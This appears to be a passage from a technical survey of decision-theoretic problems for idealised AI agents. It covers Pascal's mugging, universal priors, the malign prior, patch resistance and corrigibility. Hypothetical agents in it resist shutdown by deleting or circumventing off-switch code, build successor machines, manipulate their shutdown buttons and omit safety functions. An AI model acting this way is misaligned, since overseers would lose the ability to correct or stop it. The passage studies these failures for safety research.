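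The third version cuts the tails of the distribution. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability equal to the threshold from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In Pruss's game, it removes the 100 lowest and 100 highest prizes, which leaves the average unchanged. If the agent breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, it also chooses correctly between the first A and B.

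Whether tail cutting stops the mugger depends on the agent's other prospects. If an agent already thinks it has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, the mugger's promised reward isn't in the tail, so the agent may pay him. Designers can avoid this by cutting the tails of the changes an option makes instead of the tails of the final outcomes, but Kosonen notes that this sometimes requires the agent to choose an option that is less likely to reach some level of value and no more likely to reach any other. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the threshold leads either to favoring extreme long shots or to preferences that run in a circle, even if the threshold varies with context.

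### Risks that add up

Suppose an agent with a threshold of one in a million faces a risk of 9 in 10 million on each of a million separate occasions. It ignores the risk every time, but the chance that the harm happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 9 × 10^(−7))^1,000,000 ≈ 0.59.

Smith and Monton reply that the agent should evaluate similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to driving, where the risk of death is about 1 in a billion per mile but about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. A driver who evaluates wearing a seat belt as a lifetime policy has no reason to ignore the risk.

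That advice is sensible, but it requires designers to specify which choices are similar. A commenter on Sotala's post imagines an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. An agent that considers each disease separately ignores them all, even though the diet will more likely than not cause at least one. But if the agent groups together every far-fetched offer it might ever receive, the probability that at least one is genuine may exceed the threshold, and the agent can then no longer ignore the mugger's offer.

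The grouping problem also arises between agents. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid almost certainly strikes, although firing all the systems would probably have stopped it. If the operators instead consider their combined chance, each should fire, but a lone operator with the same individual chance of saving the Earth should still ignore it and do nothing.

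### A money pump for tail cutting

Tail cutting violates Independence, because mixing a gamble with a safe prize can push the gamble's worst outcome into the tail. Kosonen shows how an exploiter could profit from this. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the agent holds a ticket that pays $1 in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, a coin toss decides whether the agent wins $1 or loses $1 million. Overall, the agent has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Tail cutting removes the loss, so the agent values the ticket at $1.

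The exploiter says that if the 2% case arises, he will offer to cancel the coin toss for free. The agent knows it would accept, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above the threshold. But with the toss cancelled, the ticket pays $1 in 98% of cases and nothing in 2%. After cutting the tails, the agent values this at 0.97/0.98, or about $0.99, so it would rather pay half a cent now to prevent the offer. It could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing the offer later.

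Defenders can reply that the agent should evaluate whole plans. It would decide at the start to refuse the offer, keep to that decision, and pay nothing. Kosonen objects that if the 2% case arises, the agent must then insist on a coin toss that will win it $1 or lose it $1 million, when it could cancel the toss for free. The exploiter can make the possible loss as large as it likes. Kosonen thinks no plan could make this choice reasonable, though a defender might say that the plan does. Forbidding the agent to pay for something it could keep for free doesn't help either, because the exploiter can alter the probabilities very slightly, so that the agent is no longer buying exactly what it had.

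Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that the money pump makes discounting less plausible. Exploitability alone is no reason to prefer an expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility, since Lin also paid $50 for nothing. But the example counts against tail cutting even if no one exploits the agent, because the agent prefers a 1% chance of an unlimited loss and a 1% chance of a dollar to a 2% chance of nothing. Lowering the threshold makes the loss less likely but does not limit its size.

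### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney's alternative has no threshold and demands less of the agent than expected utility theory. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. On Tarsney's view, an agent must not choose a dominated option but may choose any other. In the earlier case of two actions with infinite expected utility, the agent must therefore choose the one that always leaves it five units better off, because that action dominates the other.

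This rule seems to rule out very little when options are compared in isolation. If an agent can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200, neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save at least two. Tarsney shows that uncertainty about the rest of the world can make one option dominate, provided that the agent cares about the total value in the world and not only about the difference it makes.

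Suppose the number of lives saved elsewhere is equally likely to be above or below some middle value, and the probability that it differs from that value by more than x is e^(−x/1,000). Without the agent's help, the total has a 50% chance of reaching the middle value. Saving one more life for certain raises this to about 50.05%, while a 1% chance of saving 200 raises it to about 50.09%. The gamble also gives the total a better chance of reaching any other level than the certain option does, so it dominates, and the agent must choose it.

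If the long shot has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, it can raise the 50% chance to at most 50.005%, however many lives it would save. It therefore cannot dominate saving one life for certain, and the agent may refuse it. The cutoff, about 1 in 1,000 in this example, comes from the agent's uncertainty about the world, so the designers do not have to choose it.

The cutoff falls as uncertainty grows. Suppose we replace 1,000 with 10^10 in the formula, and the agent has to give up only five dollars, or half a millionth of a life at the earlier price. The cutoff is then about 5 × 10^(−17), so an agent that shares the 10^(−16) estimate of Bostrom's Pascal must pay a mugger who promises to save more than about 7 billion lives. Below the cutoff, the agent may pay or refuse, so its designers still need another way to determine what it does.

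### The case for accepting long shots

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that an agent should accept arbitrarily small chances of sufficiently large payoffs. It is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One of his arguments uses the same effect of background uncertainty. Consider an agent that would always save one life for certain rather than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose it is so uncertain about how well life went in ancient India that the long shot dominates once this uncertain value is added to both options. The agent must then choose the long shot, even though it knows that if it studied the history and learned the true value, it would choose to save one life for certain, whatever that value was. An agent that accepted the long shot all along would avoid this conflict.

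Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general form of the principle behind this argument is also inconsistent with fanaticism. Like Lin with her two St Petersburg tickets, an agent that accepts every good enough long shot can know that it would change its mind whatever it learned.

Russell makes a similar objection to Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant galaxies. That argument assumes Separability, which says that if one option is better than another, it remains better when the same distant events are added to both. Russell adapts two gambles, X and Y, from Seidenfeld and colleagues. Each offers the same chances of the same prizes as a St Petersburg game, W, but their combined payoff is always 2 more than twice W's. Russell counts the prizes in lives saved and takes one life off every prize in X and Y, so W dominates both. By Separability, two copies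 of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But the two pairs always save exactly the same number of lives, so if only that number matters, Separability is false.

Russell finds that restricted versions of both principles, with stronger supporting assumptions, still favour fanaticism. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks all the consistent views are very strange. His criticism allows an agent to refuse long shots but gives no reason to refuse them below a fixed probability. Smith's point about precision is general, but it best supports ignoring a probability when little depends on it, and a great deal may depend on the probability that the mugger is telling the truth. An agent that ignores the tails of a distribution will even pay to stop its future self from applying the same rule. A fixed threshold is therefore an ad hoc fix. Tarsney's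 cutoff has a better claim to be principled, because it follows from stochastic dominance and the agent's own uncertainty, though it permits the agent to refuse the mugger without requiring it to.

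## Choosing a universal prior

A bound on utility, a leverage penalty and a probability threshold can each only be applied to an agent that has a prior. The universal prior is the usual candidate, but it is different for each reference machine. If the choice of machine made no difference, it would be a convention, like an agent's unit of utility.

### The invariance theorem

Any reference machine U can imitate any other machine V once it has read a compiler, a program that translates V's language into its own. If the compiler is c bits long, then for every string x,

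K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

This is the invariance theorem. Putting the compiler in front of each of V's programs also shows that U's universal prior for x is at least 2^(−c) times V's. A different compiler gives a similar bound in the other direction, so the two priors differ by at most constant factors. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives this as the usual reason for treating the choice of machine as largely insignificant.

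For prediction, those factors matter less and less as observations accumulate. A predictor's log loss on an observation is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that observation. If the compiler is 1,000 bits long, then on any sequence the predictor based on U accumulates at most 1,000 bits more loss than the one based on V. Over a million observations, the difference averages at most a thousandth of a bit each.

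The theorem fixes two machines and then lets the sequence grow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. For any given string, a designer could build a machine that prints it after reading a single bit. If a computable source generates the data, predictors based on any two machines almost surely converge on the true probabilities, but for each pair of machines there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other.

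Designers can't avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that mixtures of universal priors form exactly the same class as universal priors. Designers who average still have to decide how much weight each machine gets, and every set of weights amounts to picking one machine.

### The dogmatic prior

An agent that acts has no such theorem to rely on. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy its designers choose.

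Take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and any ordinary universal prior. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. Their dogmatic prior is the mixture

½ × (the hell environment) + (ε/2) × (the ordinary prior),

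where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive probability.

With ε = 0.01, the agent begins about 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected value of disobeying is at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly under 0.01, even if disobeying would bring the highest possible reward in every other environment. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It could spend its life collecting a reward of 0.02 per step when pulling a nearby lever would give it a reward of 1.

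Experience doesn't help, because the hell environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent remains 99% confident. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it need not learn what rewards other policies would have produced.

None of the remedies for Pascal's mugging applies here, because the rewards are already bounded and the agent assigns a probability near 1, rather than a tiny one, to the outcome it is trying to avoid. The agent also satisfies the axioms of expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, and given its own probabilities, it is rational for it to keep obeying.

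One suggested way to ensure a natural reference machine, allowing only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine, would not always exclude the dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs when ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the policy, which takes few bits if the policy is "do nothing". A compiler short enough to hardly affect prediction can therefore completely change how the agent acts. The designers would also still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by letting machines simulate each other at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looking for each machine's long-run share, but he found that no stable distribution exists.

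Leike and Hutter give a second example, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. They alter the reference machine so that every program begins with m random bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. The agent's choices then have no effect on the rewards it cares about, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and the designers must rebuild it if the agent's lifetime changes.

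### What is left of AIXI's optimality

AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, but so does an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, so a standard that did not depend on the prior would be more informative. One candidate is Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too.

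To see why, suppose a rival policy seems to beat ours. After some history, the two policies choose different actions. An environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes our policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A short program can describe this environment even if neither policy is computable, because the program stores only one finite history and one action. The rival does worse in this environment, so it does not beat our policy everywhere.

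Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. But suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left, and we choose a different machine for the measure, one that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where turning left first gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable dogmatic prior in the measure, even an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as we like.

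*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that dependence on the machine could be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure ability at chess, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. This is a sensible way to design a test, but the score can then no longer be treated as a measure of intelligence in general.

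### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting them before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and may never test it. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores more than maximizing expected reward would justify. The gap between the value of its policy and the best value it could still achieve, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in any computable environment and with any reference machine.

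The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent only with the best it could still achieve. If the agent falls into a trap where every action gives zero reward, the best it could still achieve is zero, and the gap closes. To explore enough to meet the guarantee, the agent must also try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so BayesExp might well enter such a trap if one exists.

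*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that leaves exploration to mentors by sometimes handing them control. Over the first T steps, the expected number of steps spent on this exploration grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, so the expected share of steps spent on it shrinks towards zero as T grows. However, the designers have to find suitable mentors, and an agent that explores only through them will not discover what they never try.

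Exploration is much less of a problem in environments where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that ordinary Bayesian agents eventually do as well as possible if they can always get back to where they were and give enough weight to the distant future. But assuming the world is like this rules out some computable hypotheses.

### Openness, indifference and maximum entropy

The most natural reason to want a universal prior is its openness to every hypothesis, but the dogmatic prior shows that openness is not enough for good behaviour. No real machine can be open to every hypothesis anyway. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing, at each step, the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1, and then choosing the less likely bit,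 or either bit in a tie. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half.

Solomonoff's method escapes Putnam's argument because its predictions are not computable. A machine that approximates the method has to stop calculating at some point and issue a prediction, so by that argument it fails on some computable sequence. Sven Neth argues that defenders of the method who consider a computable approximation good enough in practice can't also say that the choice of reference machine stops mattering in the long run, because two approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

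Openness to every computable source doesn't require a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's method succeeds because it gives every such source some weight, and that Occam's razor adds nothing to this explanation. He thinks an argument for one set of weights over another would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular assumption about the world.

The weights might come from the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives equal probabilities to possibilities that it has no reason to distinguish. An agent can't give equal positive probabilities to infinitely many hypotheses, because the probabilities would sum to infinity. It can treat all sequences of n bits as equally likely, but then it never learns to predict later bits from earlier ones. After a million ones in a row, it still gives a probability of one half to the next bit being a one, because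 as many sequences continue with a zero as with a one.

Solomonoff instead applied indifference to the programs, by feeding the reference machine fair coin tosses. This allows learning but doesn't single out a prior. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that the same class of universal priors results from many other random inputs, including tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Using a fair coin therefore rules out none of the universal priors if the designers can choose any reference machine.

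The principle of maximum entropy extends indifference to an agent that knows something. It selects the probability distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, among those that fit certain constraints. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, the principle gives a six a probability of about 0.35 and a one about 0.05, with the other numbers in between. *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (2026) uses the principle to let a robot assign probabilities to sentences whose truth it doesn't know. But the designers have to supply the possible outcomes and the constraints. Without any constraints, maximum entropy makes all sequences of n bits equally likely, so the agent again learns nothing.

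### A grain of truth

A weaker requirement, which game theorists call a grain of truth, is that the agent give positive probability to its actual environment. The universal prior meets this requirement whenever the environment is computable, but an environment that contains other agents may not be. If two AIXIs play a game, each considers every computable opponent, but AIXI is not computable, so neither player's prior includes the opponent it faces.

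Adding AIXI to the hypotheses does not solve the problem, because an agent that is optimal for the larger class falls outside that class too. Reflective oracles avoid this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always said no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. To avoid this contradiction, a reflective oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and a random answer is permitted.

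Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a class of hypotheses, built from such programs, that contains its own best predictor. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a related idea for players who may not know which game they are playing. Each player can treat the game and the other players as one environment, and needs a prior that includes that environment.

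A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment positive probability. This is easier to defend as a requirement of rationality than a preference for one universal machine, because an agent without it may be certain of something false. But a grain of truth mainly guarantees good prediction. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gives every computable environment positive probability and still never tries the lever.

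### Probability that the prior leaves unassigned

The missing probability comes from programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. If such a program has a probability of 0.1, and the programs that print a 0 or a 1 next have combined probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the probabilities for the next symbol add up to only 0.9. Designers can't remove these programs from the prior, because no general method identifies them.

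Wyeth and Hutter show how much depends on whether the agent takes this missing probability for death or for ignorance. In one of their examples, the agent chooses at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t), so always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If silence means death, always choosing 2 is worth

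2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

because the chance of being alive also halves with every step. Of the two policies, the agent prefers the safe one.

If the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent can consider every way of filling it in. The resulting set of probability distributions is called a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule that judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 1 from the guaranteed rewards, plus 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 from the extra unit received at each step before the predictions end. The total is 4/3, so the pessimistic agent prefers this policy, unlike the agent that treats the missing probability as death. If the designers add 0 to the possible rewards, the worst continuation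 gives no reward and the value falls back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0.

Treating silence as death also makes the zero point of the reward scale matter, although adding a constant to every utility normally doesn't affect an agent's choices. If all rewards are negative and death counts as 0, dying is the best available outcome, and Jarryd Martin and colleagues had earlier found that such agents are suicidal. Sterkenburg makes the more basic objection that if the end of the world is a real possibility, designers could encode it in the sequence as something to be predicted, and would not need missing probability to represent it.

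Pessimism is not obviously right either, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also uses pessimistic agents, which judge each option by its lowest expectation over a set of models. This suits a designer who cares most about the worst case, but the designer is choosing an attitude to risk.

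A third possibility, which Solomonoff proposed, is to ignore programs that have stopped producing output and scale up the remaining predictions to sum to 1. This can change what the agent learns. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum reports a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that an agent using the ordinary universal prior can fail to learn even this pattern, whereas one using the rescaled version learns it.

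A reflective oracle removes the missing probability by assigning it to one of the two possible next bits or dividing it between them. Kusum's predictor then learns the pattern, because its class includes a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own probabilities for the odd bits and assigns probability 1 to the repetition for the even ones. Since this hypothesis is in the class, the predictor's total surprise can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of only one half, that excess grows by one bit, so this can happen only finitely often.

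Wyeth and Hutter require utility functions to be continuous, which still allows many more goals than AIXI's sum of rewards. For example, the agent can assign a utility of 2^(−t) to a light that first comes on at step t. It can't care only about whether the light ever comes on, because after any finite time in the dark, the light could still come on later. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, designers can assign any value to an early end, subject to continuity. The pessimistic rule instead fixes the value of an unfinished history at that of its worst possible continuation. Values under this rule are easier to compute. If a program can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is not true in general under the death interpretation.

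### Agents inside the hypotheses

Programs that never fall silent may pose a different problem. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the universal prior contain intelligent beings who could manipulate anyone who relies on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument with further examples. It has five premises:

- Short programs can contain intelligent life. A program needs only simple laws of physics and enough running time for life to evolve.
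- Some of these beings want to influence other worlds, and they realise that someone there might use a universal prior to make important decisions. They can study the prior as we do, because it is a piece of mathematics.
- They can turn their universe into a hypothesis about someone else's observations. A program that simulates a universe also has to specify where in it to read off the output. The beings can find places that are easy to specify and write their predictions there.
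- They can predict well enough to be believed. They work out what the user of the prior is likely to observe and predict it correctly until a decision they care about, when they change their predictions to suit themselves.
- Their program is short enough to compete with the truth.

The last premise is the most surprising, because the beings have to describe our world as well as their own. Suppose that the true hypothesis takes 300 bits to specify our laws of physics and 200 bits to locate the agent's camera. The beings' universe might take 250 bits, and the place where they write might take another 100. Specifying the camera might then take them 100 bits instead of 200, because they care only about cameras on which a lot depends. Their program would be 450 bits long, which is 50 bits shorter than the true hypothesis and makes it about 10^15 times more probable. These numbers are invented,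 and nobody knows how to calculate the real ones. With different numbers the true hypothesis would be far more probable, and the result could also depend on the reference machine.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is simple enough, because the human brain is our only example of general intelligence and its description is not short. But the program only has to describe laws under which brains evolve. Evolving them takes an enormous number of steps, so a running-time penalty would weaken the argument, but it would also lead to the strange beliefs about physics described earlier.

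There is a better objection to the fourth premise. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a LessWrong post, points out that the argument needs understanding the prior well enough to control it to take less computing power than using it. If the two were equally hard, beings inside one of the prior's programs could hardly understand it that well. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem almost always differ widely in efficiency.

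The universal prior's guarantees limit the damage to prediction. Each time the beings mislead the agent, the evidence counts against their program. If the program gives what actually happens a probability a thousand times lower than the true hypothesis does, it loses about 10 bits, so five such lies use up a 50-bit advantage. An agent that only predicts is therefore misled into a small, finite number of errors. But a single lie may be enough to seriously harm an agent that acts, if the beings save it for a decision that the agent can't reverse.

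## Patches for specific failures, and what happens to them as systems grow

Designers can block a hypothesis or preference that makes their agent behave badly, but the repairs described so far suggest that this seldom solves the problem. An agent with capped utility may still pay the mugger, a leverage penalty makes an agent reject good data about dark energy, and a probability threshold lets small risks add up. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes fail and the difficulty reappears elsewhere. Such a problem may still be solvable, but blocking the latest bad behaviour is unlikely to solve it.

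Patch resistance can arise because some behaviour is useful for almost any goal. For example, an agent usually achieves less of its goal if someone switches it off. Suppose its designers write a shutdown function into its code, and the agent deletes the function once it can modify itself. The designers then subtract a million points for deleting or disabling the function, so the agent lets the function run but adds another that restarts the agent afterwards. They then penalise operating after a shutdown, so the agent builds a separate machine to pursue its goal while it is off.

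It can also arise because the designers' goal is too complicated to describe briefly. Designers who want people to be happy might reward smiles, but then the agent proposes pinning people's lips into a smile. If they instead reward the brain states that usually produce smiles, the agent proposes giving people heroin. If they then exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce its own opiates.

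Arbital compares this with a period when AI researchers tried to capture everyday reasoning in logical rules. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, and an earthquake sets off the alarm, but an alarm during an earthquake does not suggest a burglar. Programmers had to keep adding rules for exceptions like this, which was a sign that logical rules were the wrong tool. Probability theory handles this case without a special rule. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are independent, each happens on one night in a thousand, and either is certain to set off the alarm. Hearing the alarm then raises the probability of a burglary to about one half. Learning of an earthquake brings it back down to one in a thousand, because the alarm would have gone off anyway.

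### The next best option

Suppose an agent chooses the option x with the highest score U(x). Its designers dislike the result, so they subtract a penalty P(x) from the score of every option in some forbidden set, and the agent now maximises U(x) − P(x). If the penalty is large enough, the agent takes the best option outside the set. But an option that scores almost as well as the forbidden one often does so for the same reason, so the new choice is likely to closely resemble the old one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named after this effect.

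Suppose an agent scores its options by how much happiness they produce, and has only five:

| Option | Agent's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 90 | −100 |
| Give people cocaine | 85 | −100 |
| Tell jokes | 5 | 5 |
| Take out the rubbish | 4 | 4 |
| Tidy files | 3 | 3 |

The agent chooses heroin. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −10, so the agent switches to cocaine. A second penalty lowers cocaine's score to −15, and the agent tells jokes. It now does what its designers want, although its scoring of happiness is as wrong as before.

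Suppose the agent becomes more capable and thinks of three more options: a newly invented drug (88), paying other people to administer heroin (80), and an advertising campaign for heroin (70). None is on the forbidden list, and the agent will try them in that order as the designers block each one. In Arbital's version, the agent eventually thinks of altering people's brains directly, and by then it is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

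The more harmful options a patch misses, the sooner it fails as the agent gains options. Suppose each new option independently has a 1% chance of being a way to drug people that the patch doesn't list, and that all such options score higher than anything harmless. With 100 new options, the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000, it is over 99.99%. If a broader patch catches nine in ten of these harmful options, the chance per option falls to 0.1%, and the probability of failure is about 63% at 1,000 options and over 99.99% at 10,000. A patch that misses a tenth as many harmful options is about as likely to fail once the agent has ten times as many new options.

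The organisers of a naval wargame had a similar problem when Douglas Lenat entered it with his program Eurisko. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that favoured ships that sank themselves when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

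### Where the argument stops working

The argument depends on the agent's objective still being wrong after the patch. A chess program's objective specifies exactly which final positions count as wins, so its designers do not have to keep forbidding bad moves. If the designers of the happiness agent could specify what they value that precisely, heroin would score −100 without an added penalty.

The agent must also search widely enough to find substitutes for a blocked option. In noughts and crosses, designers who forbid the centre square can check that none of the other eight does the same job. They can't do this for every chemical, or for every way of persuading someone to take one. In a comment on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano agreed that a system that maximises an explicit objective with a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed", but he therefore expected reasonable people to build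 something else, which would limit the argument's relevance. The page's author suspected that the alternatives, once someone specified them in detail, would also turn out to maximise something over a large set of options.

Finally, the patch must cover particular cases and miss the property they have in common. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that a system might learn this property from several patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. From bans on a few colours, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Even the first ban requires some inference like this, since it has to cover white vases in any place and any light. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches might teach a system restrictions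 quite unlike any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

The same examples fit many rules. A learner that favours simple hypotheses will prefer "don't break vases" to a long list of colours, as the designers want. But if people reward the system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be simpler than any description of what they press it for. According to Arbital, examples supplied by humans also probably wouldn't cover everything people care about. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. Experiments could partly settle whether systems generalise from patches as their designers intend.

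### Indifference to a shutdown button

Designers might avoid a long list of penalties by giving the agent no reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried this for a shutdown button in *Corrigibility* (2015). They recommend against penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a penalised agent still has a reason to look for exceptions to the penalties. Even if it finds none, its designers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

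In their model, the agent acts, sees whether its programmers press the button, and acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another for shutting down safely, U_S. They want the agent to:

- shut down if someone presses the button;
- do nothing to prevent the button from being pressed;
- do nothing to cause it to be pressed;
- build other machines only if those machines also obey shutdown commands;
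- otherwise maximise U_N.

The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. At a cost of 1 unit of U_N, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on how much U_S awards for shutting down:

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
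|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent values shutdown too little, it will use resources to prevent it, and if it values shutdown too much, it will use resources to cause it. With a value of 10, the agent leaves the button alone. But a fixed value won't work for long, because the value of continuing changes as the agent acts and learns. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown.

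Armstrong had proposed a way to keep the two values equal, known as utility indifference. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N if not pressed, given a] − E[U_S if pressed, given a].

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal operation and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N if not pressed, given a] whether or not the button is pressed. The agent won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when told to, because nothing it does after the press can alter the correction.

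Soares and colleagues found two serious defects, one of which concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction equipment, and a function that stops the equipment during a shutdown would reduce the project's value from 10 to 9.9. Without this function, a shutdown would cause an accident that U_S rates at −1,000, compared with 0 for a safe stop. But leaving the function out also raises the correction from 9.9 to 1,010, so the agent expects 10 even if someone presses the button. It therefore omits the function to gain 0.1, and would do so however bad the accident was.

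The other defect is that the agent tries to manage the news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 units of U_N for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises the expected value of U_N given no press to 10, so the agent builds the arm. It would do the same with a lottery ticket that had a one in a billion chance of winning, and would value the ticket as if it were certain to win. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that its programmers would press it.

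Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempted fixes. One gives normal operation a fixed weight of 75% and shutdown 25%, whatever the real chance that the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The agent plans to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and evaluates this plan as if the chance of impact were only 25%.

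Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered setting the weight on shutdown to the real probability that the button is pressed, and looking for a plan that leaves this probability unchanged. In the asteroid case there may be no such plan. If the weight is 10%, the agent prefers to press the button when the asteroid hits, which makes the real probability 99%. If the weight is 99%, it prefers to press when the asteroid misses, which makes the probability 1%, and the cycle repeats. Their full proposal makes the agent ignore any connection between the button and the events that lead to a press. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably misbehave too, because it might give the actual world a probability close to zero.

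Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied a more limited problem that does have a solution. They considered learning agents that cannot modify themselves, and asked only that the agents not learn to avoid interruptions. Q-learning, a common method, already meets this condition. It values each situation by the best action available there, so an interruption doesn't lower that value. Sarsa, another method, learns from the rewards the agent actually receives and can learn to avoid interruptions, but a simple change to its updates prevents this. These methods work because the agents' options are limited. An agent that could rewrite its own code or build other machines would also need a reason to preserve its response to the button.

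### Go programs and newly trained opponents

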